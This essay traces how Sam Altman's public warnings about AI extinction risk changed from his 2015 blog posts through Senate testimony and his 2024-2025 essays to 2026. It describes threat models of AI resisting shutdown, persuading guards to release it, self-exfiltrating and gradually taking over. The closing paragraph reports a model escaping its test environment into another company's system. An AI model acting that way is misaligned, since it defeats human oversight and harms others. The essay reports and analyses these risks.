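# How Sam Altman's emphasis on extinction risk changed from 2015 to 2025

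## The warnings of 2015

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has talked publicly about the end of humanity for more than a decade, with varying emphasis. In 2015 he said superhuman machines were probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. His essays of 2024 and 2025 hardly mention catastrophe, but he resumed his warnings in 2026. Observers disagree about whether these changes reflect strategy, a real change of mind, money or politics.

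Altman and Elon Musk launched OpenAI as co-chairs in December 2015, which prompted Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a blogger's worried essay about giving such a technology to everybody. At the start of that year, Altman was president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that invests small sums in very young companies. Graham (2014) had announced the appointment in *Sam Altman for President*. Before that, according to Startup Grind (2015), Altman had studied computer science at Stanford, worked in its AI lab, and co-founded Loopt, a start-up that Green Dot bought in 2012. His statements from early 2015 are a useful baseline because he did not yet have an AI laboratory to defend or raise money for.

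Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. Existential risk is broader and includes any permanent loss of humanity's future. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. In 2015 Altman called it superhuman machine intelligence, or SMI, because he thought "artificial" made it sound unreal or second-rate. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop those systems.

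The charity evaluator GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) used an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to illustrate how a failure of alignment becomes a loss of control. A factory AI is given the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the Earth, and then more of the universe, into paperclips. The AI understands the precise goal its designers gave it and pursues it with great competence, but the goal is flawed.

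How much someone talks about extinction risk doesn't necessarily reflect how likely they think extinction is. They may think it unlikely but discuss it constantly because the stakes are so large, or think it quite likely but keep quiet because the subject frightens customers. Public statements are direct evidence of emphasis and only indirect evidence of belief. In any text, however, a reader can check whether Altman names extinction, how central he makes it, and what remedy he proposes.

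### Why Altman thought people should be afraid

Altman published *Machine intelligence, part 1* on his personal blog on 25 February 2015 and promised the second half for the next day. Part 2 appeared on 2 March, according to the time stamps in a copy of the blog on Hugging Face, a site where people share data sets and AI models. VentureBeat reported on part 2 the same day and dated part 1 to the week before, which is consistent with the time stamps.

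Altman opened by writing that superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) "is probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of ..." The word "probably" qualifies SMI's rank among threats, and he gave no figure for the chance of extinction in either post. He thought other threats were more certain to happen, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high mortality rate. But he thought such a virus would probably leave survivors somewhere, whereas SMI could kill every human in the universe. He also noted that people already feared most of the other big threats, which is another reason to emphasize SMI.

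Altman argued that SMI could wipe out humanity out of indifference, without being evil as it is in science fiction. It would be pursuing some other goal, and most goals could make use of resources that humans are now using. He compared this to hand-washing, in which people kill bacteria to keep them from getting in the way, not out of ill will.

Altman thought that somebody would eventually give a program "survive and reproduce" as its fitness function, the quantity it is meant to maximise. Even if nobody did, survival would probably be a useful subgoal of many other functions, since a program that no longer runs achieves nothing. Programs also reach their goals in ways their authors did not foresee, which Altman said he had learned as a student in the Stanford lab. If humans stopped being the fittest species, evolution might continue without them. "In some sense, this is the system working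 as designed," he wrote, adding that as a human he felt we should fight it.

Much of this is Bostrom's argument in plainer language, and Altman recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) as the best thing he had seen on the topic. Part 1 relies mainly on two of the book's ideas. The first is that a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal, including a pointless one such as calculating the digits of pi. The second is that nearly any final goal gives a system reason to gather resources and remove threats to itself. In a passage that GiveWell quotes, Bostrom described the consequence: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

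In 2015 this was a minority view among people who built AI. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, reported that many prominent researchers found his basic views implausible or a distraction, and that Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had spoken of a "Frankenstein complex". GiveWell favoured preparing for the danger, but it also set out the conditions the argument depends on. The system must reason across a very wide range of domains and act as an agent that chooses actions by their expected consequences, and superior intelligence must bring the power to dominate. GiveWell also noted that a system might satisfy a bad goal harmlessly, for instance by tampering with its own reward signal. Altman, who was writing a short case for people not yet worried about AI, discussed none of these points.

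He wrote that surviving SMI "may not be possible." He also discussed the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a universe with so many stars shows no sign of other civilisations. One of his "top 4 favorite explanations" was that biological life always ends up creating machine intelligence, which wipes it out and then for some reason makes itself undetectable. This is the bleakest passage in the post but also the most playful, and he presented the idea as one of several possible answers to an unsolved puzzle, not as a forecast.

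### How soon, and how sudden

Altman hedged far more about timing than about danger. He wrote that most people in the field felt SMI was "still many, many years away", and he called it "probably still somewhat far away". In part 2 he was more definite, calling it "probably still decades away". He conceded that forty years of work had brought little progress on the parts that seemed really hard, such as learning and creativity. He thought researchers might be completely off track or just one algorithm short, and he found it difficult to hold a strong opinion on whether SMI was ten years away or a hundred.

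He also gave reasons not to be complacent. He argued that people kept redefining intelligence whenever a program mastered something, as they had with chess and *Jeopardy*, and that a small technical step might have a very large effect, since human brains differ little from chimpanzee brains yet produce wildly different abilities. In a footnote to part 2, he invited readers to estimate when computers would have the speed and memory to simulate a brain, given its roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses and an average of five firings a second per neuron. Those figures work out to about 500 trillion signals a second across the synapses, though Altman did not do this calculation or name a year.

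Altman worried more about the speed of the final stage than about its date. He argued that human programmers and computing power were improving exponentially, and that self-improving software would add another exponential. Progress might look slow "and then all of a sudden go vertical", at which point things could get out of control very quickly. Writers on the subject call this a fast or hard take-off. In brackets, in the sentence about progress going vertical, Altman also allowed that the change could be so gradual that "we may barely perceive it happening". Quotations of the post tend to leave out the bracketed remark, but because of it he could later come to expect a gradual path without contradicting anything he wrote in 2015. Bostrom also thought a fast or medium take-off more likely but did not rule out a slow one, and GiveWell pointed out that chess programs took decades to get from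 the level of strong human players to beating all of them.

Altman ended part 1 by criticizing people who agree that SMI would be very dangerous but think it will never come or is *definitely* very far off. He called that "sloppy, dangerous thinking". He was objecting to their certainty, since he also expected SMI to be decades away.

### What he asked of governments

In *Machine intelligence, part 2* Altman turned to the remedy. He thought governments generally regulated technology too much, and he made an exception here because the survival of humanity was in question. The United States and every other government should regulate the development of SMI, through a new agency in the American case, because Washington had in his view destroyed its trust with the technology industry. He wanted the rules to cover deliberate misuse, such as an attack on financial markets or air traffic control,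 and also accidents, in which somebody builds SMI and it then behaves unpredictably. He proposed five measures:

1. **Observation.** Regulators would look around the world for groups that were training a significant machine intelligence or already had help from one. Companies would show regulators their current capabilities from time to time, without having to reveal their methods.
2. **Safeguards during development.** Past a certain checkpoint, the rules could confine work to computers with no network connection, require a human to approve each round of self-improvement, and send parts of the code to outside reviewers.
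3. **Operating rules for the first SMI.** It must do no direct or indirect harm to humanity. It should detect other SMI under development but take no action against it, and otherwise have no effect on the world.
4. **Money.** Groups that complied would get plenty of research funding, safety researchers especially.
5. **A plan for coexistence.** Altman thought the most optimistic version was some kind of merger between humans and machines, and that nobody had to settle this yet.

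Altman acknowledged that the safeguards would probably stop only accidental errors, because humans would always be the weak link. He cited the "AI-in-a-box" thought experiments, in which a confined AI talks its guard into letting it out. He also acknowledged that nobody knew how to implement the operating rules. The third measure in effect requires somebody to solve alignment first, and Altman wanted the research to start at once.

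Altman answered the objection that regulation would only push SMI abroad by arguing that a little regulation would not outweigh American companies' head start and density of talent. He wanted "minimal drag on innovation", but accepted that there would be some. He also mentioned the good outcome, in which SMI solves many of humanity's serious problems, but wrote that "in my opinion it is not the default case". This is one of the most useful sentences in the two posts to compare with his later essays, because in it he stated what he expected to happen if nobody intervened.

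Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts, especially Dario Amodei. The others were Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser, Patrick Collison, Geoff Ralston, Matt Bush and Paul Buchheit. Three of the seven worked on this problem. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, Muehlhauser had led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit devoted to the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, and Amodei, who later founded OpenAI's rival Anthropic, was advising GiveWell's researchers on the science. Being thanked does not mean they endorsed what he wrote. In calling for regulation, Altman had gone further than GiveWell, which that August judged it "premature" to advocate regulation because so few people understood the risks or the policy options.

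The press treated Altman's warning as one of several. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) grouped part 2 with recent warnings from Musk and Bill Gates, as VentureBeat had done. The later accusation that Altman was echoing Musk's fears to win him over starts from the similarity between their warnings. That similarity proves little by itself, because many people had just read Bostrom.

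Altman raised the danger or the regulation of AI in four of the eight posts he published between 14 January and 3 March. In a fifth, *Technology predictions*, he mocked the doubters without mentioning danger. He listed famous forecasts that had turned out wrong and ended with the view that SMI is "prima facie ridiculous", which he attributed to "Many otherwise smart people, 2015". His emphasis and his proposed remedy varied between posts. In *The Software Revolution*, on 16 February, he wrote of an AI "that could end human life" and thought a few hundred people with laptops might be enough to build one. But he used extinction as an example of a broader concern, the concentration of power in small groups, which was one of his two main worries in the post, along with job losses. He still wanted sensible legal safeguards, but he put more hope in keeping the good side ahead: "maybe we can make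 a good AI that stops the bad one." He therefore already had an argument for building AI ten months before OpenAI's launch.

### The end of the world and great companies

Altman made his best-known remark of 2015 in early June at Open Air, a technology conference run by Airbnb, where the company's head of engineering, Mike Curtis, interviewed him on stage. Weinberger (2015), in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm ...*, reported him as saying that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies". TechRadar's *AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world* gives a fuller wording, which includes "sort of" before "lead" and describes the companies as "created with serious machine learning".

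Altman also talked that day about a financial bubble, how to pick founders, and why people would rather live near a coal plant than a nuclear one. He complained that people are more sensitive to "theatrical extreme risk" than to the slow and boring kind. His point was that a nuclear meltdown is very improbable. He had just brought up the end of the world himself, but he had not said the same of the danger from SMI. Asked what he would do as President Obama, he said he would commit "maybe $100 billion" to research on AI safety, and added that he had recently invested in a company doing such research.

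Writers have since disagreed about how seriously to take Altman's remarks. Galef (2015) took them at face value in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. He noted that $100 billion was 10,000 times the size of the institute's grant programme, which Musk had funded with $10 million. Shin (2023), in *Fortune*, judged the line "at least partially in jest". Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world*, written after the quotation had gone viral again without its date or its second half, denied that the line was a forecast.

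This half-joke is decent evidence of emphasis, since Altman was willing to name the worst outcome to a technology audience alongside the commercial opportunity. It is poor evidence of what he believed. "Probably", "most likely" and "sort of" do not add up to a percentage, so quoting the line as a prediction that doom is more likely than not gives it a precision it lacks. The laugh does not prove that he was insincere either, because he had made the same case three months earlier, at length and mostly seriously. The $100 billion was hypothetical and would have been someone else's money. His own investment would be the strongest evidence, but Weinberger's report gives neither the company's name nor the amount.

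## From the founding of OpenAI to the Senate and the extinction statement, 2015 to 2023

OpenAI's founders wrote in their launch announcement of December 2015 that human-level AI could greatly benefit society, or greatly damage it if built or used badly. They did not mention extinction. They made the laboratory a non-profit so that its work would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", a phrase the psychologist Gary Marcus later read to the US Senate. At the same hearing, in May 2023, Altman said the founders had wanted to build the technology "with humanity's best interests at heart", at a time when few people took seriously the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). He also said that the possibility of serious harm to the world was "why we started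 the company". He was recalling events from more than seven years earlier and had a company to defend, but his account fits the hope he expressed in February 2015 that a good AI might stop a bad one.

Altman's essay *The Merge* (2017) still described danger, but in softer words. In 2015 he had thought some kind of merger between humans and machines was the most optimistic plan for coexistence. Now he called it "probably our best-case scenario", because he expected two species that both want to dominate the planet to come into conflict. The alternative he saw was that humans would serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade into an evolutionary tree branch", which is close to a description of extinction. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.) The essay also says superhuman AI will arrive "unless we destroy ourselves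 first", which refers to people wiping themselves out before it arrives, not to extinction caused by AI. Altman asked for worldwide coordination but proposed no particular rules.

Altman (2021) did not discuss catastrophe in *Moore's Law for Everything*, published on 16 March that year, and he used the word "align" only for the incentives of companies, investors and citizens. Moore's Law is the observation that chips double in power for the same price about every two years, and he wanted the same for housing, education and food. He feared that power would shift from labour to capital and leave most people worse off unless governments changed their policies. He proposed an American Equity Fund that would each year collect 2.5% of the value of large companies, in shares, and 2.5% of the value of private land, in dollars. He estimated that within a decade it could pay every American adult about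 $13,500 a year.

In 2015 Altman gave self-improving software as his reason for thinking that things could get out of control very quickly. In 2021 he again described machines that help to build smarter machines, but this time as "a recursive loop of innovation" that would speed up a revolution he expected to create "phenomenal wealth". The 2021 essay was about taxes, so its omission of extinction is weak evidence of what he believed. But *The Software Revolution*, his February 2015 post, was also about jobs and concentrated power, and it did mention an AI that could end human life. His optimistic economic writing about AI therefore began at least three years before his 2024 essays, and before ChatGPT made OpenAI famous.

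### "Lights out for all of us"

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In January 2023 Altman described the best and worst cases for AI in an interview with StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter. He said the bad case "is like lights out for all of us". *Fortune* put the remark in a headline (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both ...*).

The longer passage in *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, posted on the forum LessWrong, complicates the quotation. Altman said it was "impossible to overstate the importance of AI safety and alignment work" and that he wanted much more of it. But the danger he could see clearly was "accidental misuse", and he denied that an AI would wake up and decide to be evil. He added that the older school of AI safety writers revealed more about themselves than they intended when they described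 AGI. One forum reader objected that he was "inventing a guy to be mad at". The objection has some force, because Bostrom's argument, which Altman had recommended to his readers in 2015, doesn't depend on an AI being evil. Altman was as blunt about the outcome as he had been eight years earlier, but he had moved away from the people whose explanation he once used.

A month later he set out a fuller position in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Its main practical idea is iterative deployment, which means releasing ever stronger systems step by step so that society and developers can learn and adapt. Altman hoped this would reduce the number of "one shot to get it right" situations. He wrote that a misaligned superintelligence "could cause grievous harm to the world", and so could an autocratic regime with a decisive lead. Much as he had in 2015, he expected the final stages to go quickly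 even if the transition started slowly.

In the sentence people quote most, Altman wrote that OpenAI would be glad if those who think the risks are fictitious were proved right, but that it would "operate as if these risks are existential". Someone could commit to acting this way while thinking the chance of disaster was 50%, or 1%, so the sentence reveals little about his own estimate. To reduce the risks, he wanted independent audits before releases, public standards for when to stop a training run, and government insight into large runs. He also thought the most advanced developers might at some point have to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power.

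Altman had sent a draft to Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In Soares's *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, it is possible to see some of what changed:

- Soares disliked the hope that AGI would be "an amplifier of human will", and Altman changed this to an amplifier "of humanity".
- Soares called a promise to change plans if the dangers of deployment grew too vague. Altman specified that he meant plans "around continuous deployment".
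- Soares wrote that research on capabilities had run far ahead of research on alignment, and that "we die" if this goes on. Altman added a sentence saying that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase.

Altman did not change the sentences about existential risk and grievous harm, both of which Soares had applauded. Soares concluded that the edits made room for more points of view but reflected no real change of mind on the important disagreements. The main disagreement was about iterative deployment. Altman thought that experience with weak systems would prepare people for strong ones. Soares expected a sharp jump in abilities whatever the release schedule. He thought people would then face a problem they had only one attempt to solve, and that practice on weak systems would not be enough. He suspected that iterative deployment was a rationalization for continuing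 to do exciting work. He welcomed the public commitments but thought OpenAI was "on track to get everyone killed".

Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, by the blogger behind Slate Star Codex, raised a similar doubt using an imaginary oil company that promises to do an amazing job on climate change at some indefinite point in the future while it keeps pumping oil. The blogger wondered whether such people were lying, or whether their profits would lead them to wait for a final proof of danger that never comes. Both critics accepted that Altman's words about risk were strong but doubted that OpenAI would act on them.

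### Under oath

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, alongside Gary Marcus and IBM's Christina Montgomery. The chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity. "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," Blumenthal said, calling that his own biggest nightmare. He then asked Altman what his was.

Altman did not correct him. He replied that the effect on jobs was hard to predict, that there would be far better jobs in the end, and that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, was "a tool, not a creature". When Marcus spoke, he said he did not think Altman's worst fear was employment, and pointed out that "he never told us what his worst fear actually is." Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said his worst fears were that the field, the technology and the industry would "cause significant harm to the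 world", which could happen in many ways. He added, "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

So Altman had two direct openings to explain his most famous warning, and used neither. In nearly three hours of spoken testimony he never said "extinction" or "existential". The person who came closest was Senator John Kennedy, who asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology "to kill all of us", and to name two or three reforms. Altman had three:

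1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities. It could take the licence away and enforce safety standards.
2. Models would have to pass specific tests for dangerous capabilities before release. One example was whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", that is, copy itself and escape from its developers' computers.
3. Outside experts would audit models against those standards, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

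Altman told Kennedy that the second measure responded to the hypothesis about killing everyone. This is the strongest evidence in the transcript that he had extinction in mind, though a listener could easily have missed it.

Altman told other senators he thought the simplest trigger for a licence was the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred to define it by what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He said licensing was meant for models approaching AGI, not those that existed then. He wanted the burden to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and to spare start-ups and open-source projects, but critics have since accused him of seeking rules that would protect his own company. For international standards, he pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear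 facilities.

Senator Josh Hawley asked about an open letter, which Marcus had signed, calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman said the letter framed the issue wrongly and that tests and audits mattered more than the length of a pause. He expected that OpenAI would someday find something it did not understand and need to stop, but so far he saw nothing that would keep the company from training its next model.

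His mildness has innocent explanations. The senators mostly asked about elections, copyright, privacy and jobs, and Altman said near the end that he thought it was appropriate to spend most of the time on current risks. He added that more capable systems were "maybe not super far" off and deserved discussion too. Marcus, who was not an ally of Altman's but sat next to him, said Altman's sincerity about his fears was physically apparent. Blumenthal mentioned that he and Altman had talked privately, and Altman may have been franker then than he was in public.

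### Two statements in May

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his fellow co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used the phrase "existential risk" twice in about two pages. They wrote that within ten years AI could conceivably exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. In 2015 Altman had called such machines "probably still decades away".

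The three men wanted the leading developers to coordinate, either by joining a project run by major governments or by agreeing to limit how fast capabilities grow each year. They also wanted an agency like the IAEA for superintelligence, which would inspect systems above a threshold, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment. They thought it should concentrate on existential risk and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. They acknowledged that how to make a superintelligence safe was still "an open research question".

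They also defended building superintelligence, which they believed would greatly improve the world and would be risky and difficult to stop. They said the cost of building it was falling, the number of builders was rising, and a ban would need something like a global surveillance regime, which might not work either. A person who thinks superintelligence might end humanity can still feel justified in building it if they believe nobody can stop it, so Altman's work at OpenAI does not by itself prove that he had stopped believing his warnings.

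On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence CAIS statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Altman signed it, along with several hundred others, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sutskever, Bill Gates, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks.

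Altman had avoided the word "extinction" in the Senate, but he then signed a one-sentence statement that used it, though someone else had chosen the word. The organizers kept the sentence short so that people who disagreed about much else could sign. Signatories did not have to say how likely extinction was, how it would happen or what governments should do.

### Compared with 2015

Altman gave his 2015 warning on a personal blog, but by 2023 he was running the best-known AI company in the world, testifying under oath, and signing a declaration with his main competitors. His proposals had also become more practical. In 2015 he had wanted a new American agency and outside reviewers, and he now added licences that the agency could revoke, a threshold based on computing power, named tests, and international inspectors. But he no longer proposed confining development to computers with no network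 connection, or requiring a human to approve each round of self-improvement.

Altman's argument that AI could cause extinction was much less developed in 2023 than in 2015. He had explained in 2015 why a machine with a harmless goal might kill everyone, but he did not do so in any of the 2023 statements. Someone who knew only the Senate testimony could reasonably have concluded, as Blumenthal did, that he was mostly talking about jobs.

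He had also changed what he said about the likely result. In 2015 he said of the good outcome that "it is not the default case", and in February 2023 he still wrote that success was "far from guaranteed". But in May 2023 he and his co-authors wrote that they believed superintelligence would lead to "a much better world than what we can imagine today".

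## The essays of 2024 and 2025, and the renewed warnings of 2026

Altman published four essays about the future of AI between September 2024 and June 2025, and he did not name extinction in any of them. The first was *The Intelligence Age*, which the lawyer Ralph Losey (2024) reproduced almost whole, with his own comments, in *Can AI Really Save the Future?*. The others were *Reflections* (January 2025), *Three Observations* (February 2025) and *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). Altman published all four on his personal site, where he had also published his 2015 warnings, so the choice of outlet doesn't explain the difference.

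| Text | Extinction named? | Alignment | Other dangers named | Remedy offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Machine intelligence*, parts 1 and 2 (2015) | Yes, as the central subject | Explains how a machine pursuing some other goal could kill everyone | Engineered viruses; deliberate misuse of AI | Regulation, a new US agency, limits on development, money for safety research |
| *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) | No | Not mentioned | Scarce computing power, wars over it, AI as a tool for the rich, changes to jobs | More chips and energy, cheaper computing |
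| *Reflections* (January 2025) | No | One mention, as research OpenAI should lead | None specified | Gradual release, learning from use, "great care" |
| *Three Observations* (February 2025) | No | Not mentioned, though safety is | Authoritarian surveillance, power shifting from labour to capital | Cheap and widely shared AI, more individual control, perhaps a "compute budget" for everyone |
| *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) | No | First on the list of things to do | Lost jobs, concentrated power | Solve alignment, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available |

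### What replaced extinction in the essays

In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days (!)", or might take longer. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*, calculated that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 days is just under fourteen. By Altman's own estimate, the superintelligence he had warned about in 2015 was now much closer, but he wrote much less about what it might do.

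Altman attributed the progress to deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, which kept improving as developers spent more on it. He wrote that some details still had to be worked out, but "it's a mistake to get distracted by any particular challenge", because "we will solve the remaining problems". He didn't mention alignment, which is presumably one of those problems.

In his 2024 essay, Altman wrote of "very complex and extremely high-stakes challenges" and conceded that the story would not be entirely positive. The danger he spelled out was that if people built too little infrastructure, AI would become "a very limited resource that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for the rich, so he called for building more. He proposed nothing that would slow anyone down, whereas in 2015 he had wanted regulation and accepted that it would slow developers a little. Heise's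 article *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reported critics' complaints that he had left out existential risk.

*Reflections*, which Altman published in January 2025, is mostly a memoir of ChatGPT's first two years and of the weekend in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired him. In it, he wrote that the best way to make an AI system safe was "by iteratively and gradually releasing it into the world". He had set out this policy, called iterative deployment, in February 2023, when he also warned of a misaligned superintelligence. *Reflections* repeats the policy but leaves out that warning and doesn't explain what might go wrong.

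Altman was also "now confident we know how to build AGI", and OpenAI was beginning to aim at superintelligence. He came closest to a warning when he wrote that everyone would soon see how important it was "to act with great care, while still maximizing broad benefit and empowerment".

*Three Observations* is about economics, and its argument runs as follows:

1. The intelligence of a model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it. Each equal step up in intelligence therefore means multiplying the resources by the same factor.
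2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. Altman's example was the price per token (a token is a fragment of text), which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.
3. The social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

The first observation alone would discourage investment, because each equal improvement costs more than the last. Altman used the third to justify the investment, arguing that although improvement comes at a steady rate, each step is worth so much more than the last that exponentially growing spending still pays off. He saw no reason for spending to stop growing this way soon. He cited token prices as evidence for the second observation but gave no measurements for the third, on which his conclusion depends.

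In this essay, Altman treated safety as something to balance against freedom. He expected some unpopular "decisions and limitations related to AGI safety", but he thought the general direction should be to give individuals more control, including by open-sourcing more. The likely alternative he saw was authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance. He had feared concentrated power since *The Software Revolution* in 2015, but he now used that fear to argue for loosening control over the technology. He also returned to his 2021 worry about labour and capital, this time suggesting that everyone on Earth could be given an allowance of computing power.

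*The Gentle Singularity* is the hardest of the four to classify. Altman opened it by writing that "the takeoff has started", and he called AI's help with AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Self-improvement had frightened him in 2015, but he now expected people to find the experience "impressive but manageable". He described progress as one smooth curve that looks vertical only to people looking ahead.

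His proposed path began with solving the alignment problem, which he defined as being able to "robustly guarantee" that AI systems learn and act towards what people collectively want over the long term. Superintelligence should become cheap and widely available only after that. This demanding standard would satisfy many people who worry about extinction. His example of misaligned AI, though, was the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling by exploiting their short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. The example is fair, since a feed is optimized for a goal that its users don't share, but it makes failure look like a bad habit. In 2015, he had illustrated the danger by comparing humans to the bacteria that people wash off their hands.

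He also expected that "some things will go really wrong" and that society would learn and adapt quickly. Society could not learn from its own extinction, so this reassurance holds only if extinction does not happen.

Two of the four essays that omit extinction, *The Intelligence Age* and *The Gentle Singularity*, are much better evidence than the others that Altman had decided to talk about superintelligence differently. Both are general accounts of what it will mean for humanity, which was also the subject of his 2015 posts. *Reflections* marked an anniversary and *Three Observations* was about costs and returns, so he could have left extinction out of either without having changed his mind about it.

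### What he said aloud in 2025

In conversation he was less reassuring. On 22 July 2025 he took questions at a conference on capital rules for large banks, and the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025) includes his fullest answer about risk that year. Rob Blackwell of the financial firm IntraFi pointed out that decades of science fiction had taught people AI would eventually kill them all, and asked what kept Altman up at night. Altman described three "scary categories":

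- **Misuse.** Somebody hostile gets superintelligence before the rest of the world has a version powerful enough to defend itself. They might design a bioweapon, attack the American power grid or break into the financial system and take everyone's money.
- **Loss of control.** The AI doesn't want people to turn it off. He compared this to a science fiction film and said it concerned him less than misuse, but that it would be "a very grave concern if it came to pass". OpenAI and other companies did a lot of alignment work to prevent it.
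- **Accidental takeover.** The models never rebel, but people come to rely on systems much smarter than themselves, and society drifts in a strange direction "even without a drop of malevolence from anyone".

Altman listed loss of control, by that name, a month after publishing an essay whose example of misalignment was a social media feed. He also complained that OpenAI kept flashing "the warning lights" about its models' biological and cybersecurity abilities and that the world wasn't taking the warnings seriously. Readers who knew his views only from the essays might not have realized he had these concerns.

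He illustrated accidental takeover with chess. For a few months after computers became better than people, he recalled, a human and a computer together could beat either alone. Then the computers improved until the human only made the team worse. He imagined a president who could do no better than follow the advice of "ChatGPT-7" without understanding it. He also imagined handing OpenAI over to an AI for the same reason. Each decision might be correct, but people would have given up much of their decision-making to a system they didn't understand. Altman used the phrase "loss of control" only for an AI that rebels, but a society that can no longer correct the system it relies on has lost control too. If that loss became permanent, it could count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone were still alive.

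Blackwell had asked about AI killing everyone. Altman neither accepted nor rejected the premise, and he did not describe any of his three dangers as leading to extinction. Earlier in the session, he had said he was "very much in the tool camp" on whether AI is a tool or a creature, much as he had told the Senate in 2023.

That same week, *Fortune* covered his appearance on the comedian Theo Von's podcast in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* (Lichtenberg, 2025), with "No one knows what happens next" in the headline. Altman used the same words at the Federal Reserve when talking about jobs. They express uncertainty, and it would be a stretch to call them a warning of catastrophe.

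In October he returned to accidental takeover in an interview at the Progress Conference, recorded in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). The economist Tyler Cowen had asked about chatbots that encourage users' delusions. Altman thought OpenAI could deal with the small number of people close to a psychotic break, but he worried more about everybody else. He said that if the whole world talks to one model, and the model keeps learning from the world, it might subtly convince people of something without intending to. He called this "much scarier and more interesting" than deliberate misuse or a misaligned AI that takes over on purpose. Cowen replied that in his experience as a professor people are pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

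Altman was not very consistent about handing decisions to AI. In July he used giving OpenAI to an AI as an example of how things could go wrong. In October he told Cowen "shame on me" if OpenAI did not become the first big company with an AI chief executive, and he asked how to speed that up. One can hold both views, since letting an AI run a single well-supervised company is different from letting AI run a civilisation, but he didn't explain how to keep the first from leading to the second. He also told Cowen that an agent with a serious chance of copying itself across the internet and emptying bank accounts probably needs "some oversight". In 2023 he had wanted a licensing agency and a test for self-replication before release.

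Altman still talked about losing control of AI when a banker asked, and in October he brought up AI takeover unprompted. The reassurance was mostly in the essays, which he had time to word carefully. He didn't predict extinction, estimate its likelihood or argue against it in the essays or in these two long conversations.

### The warnings of 2026

On 10 April 2026 a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. The 20-year-old suspect had written about his fear that AI would lead to human extinction, according to Semafor's *Altman links attack to 'great anxiety' over AI* (2026). Within hours, Altman wrote in a blog post that the "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" because people were witnessing "the largest change to society in a long time, and perhaps ever". He also asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", as Fortune (2026) reported.

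Altman's reason for using the word "justified" was the size of the change to society, which covers much more than extinction. The word is easy to read as agreement about extinction because he wrote it straight after an attack by somebody who apparently feared it. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that he also wrote that AI should not concentrate power too much and that its governance should be democratic. He had raised the same concerns in his 2025 essays, in much less sombre circumstances.

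In July he called the chance of extinction "very low", without giving a number. This direct statement is better evidence of what he believes than anything in the essays, though one listener could take "very low" to mean one in twenty and another one in a million. The statement is compatible with his 2015 claim that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, since the greatest of several unlikely threats may still be unlikely. It is harder to reconcile with his other claim from 2015, that a good outcome was "not the default case".

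Also in July, an OpenAI model left its test environment during an evaluation and got into another company's system, an incident Altman later called OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

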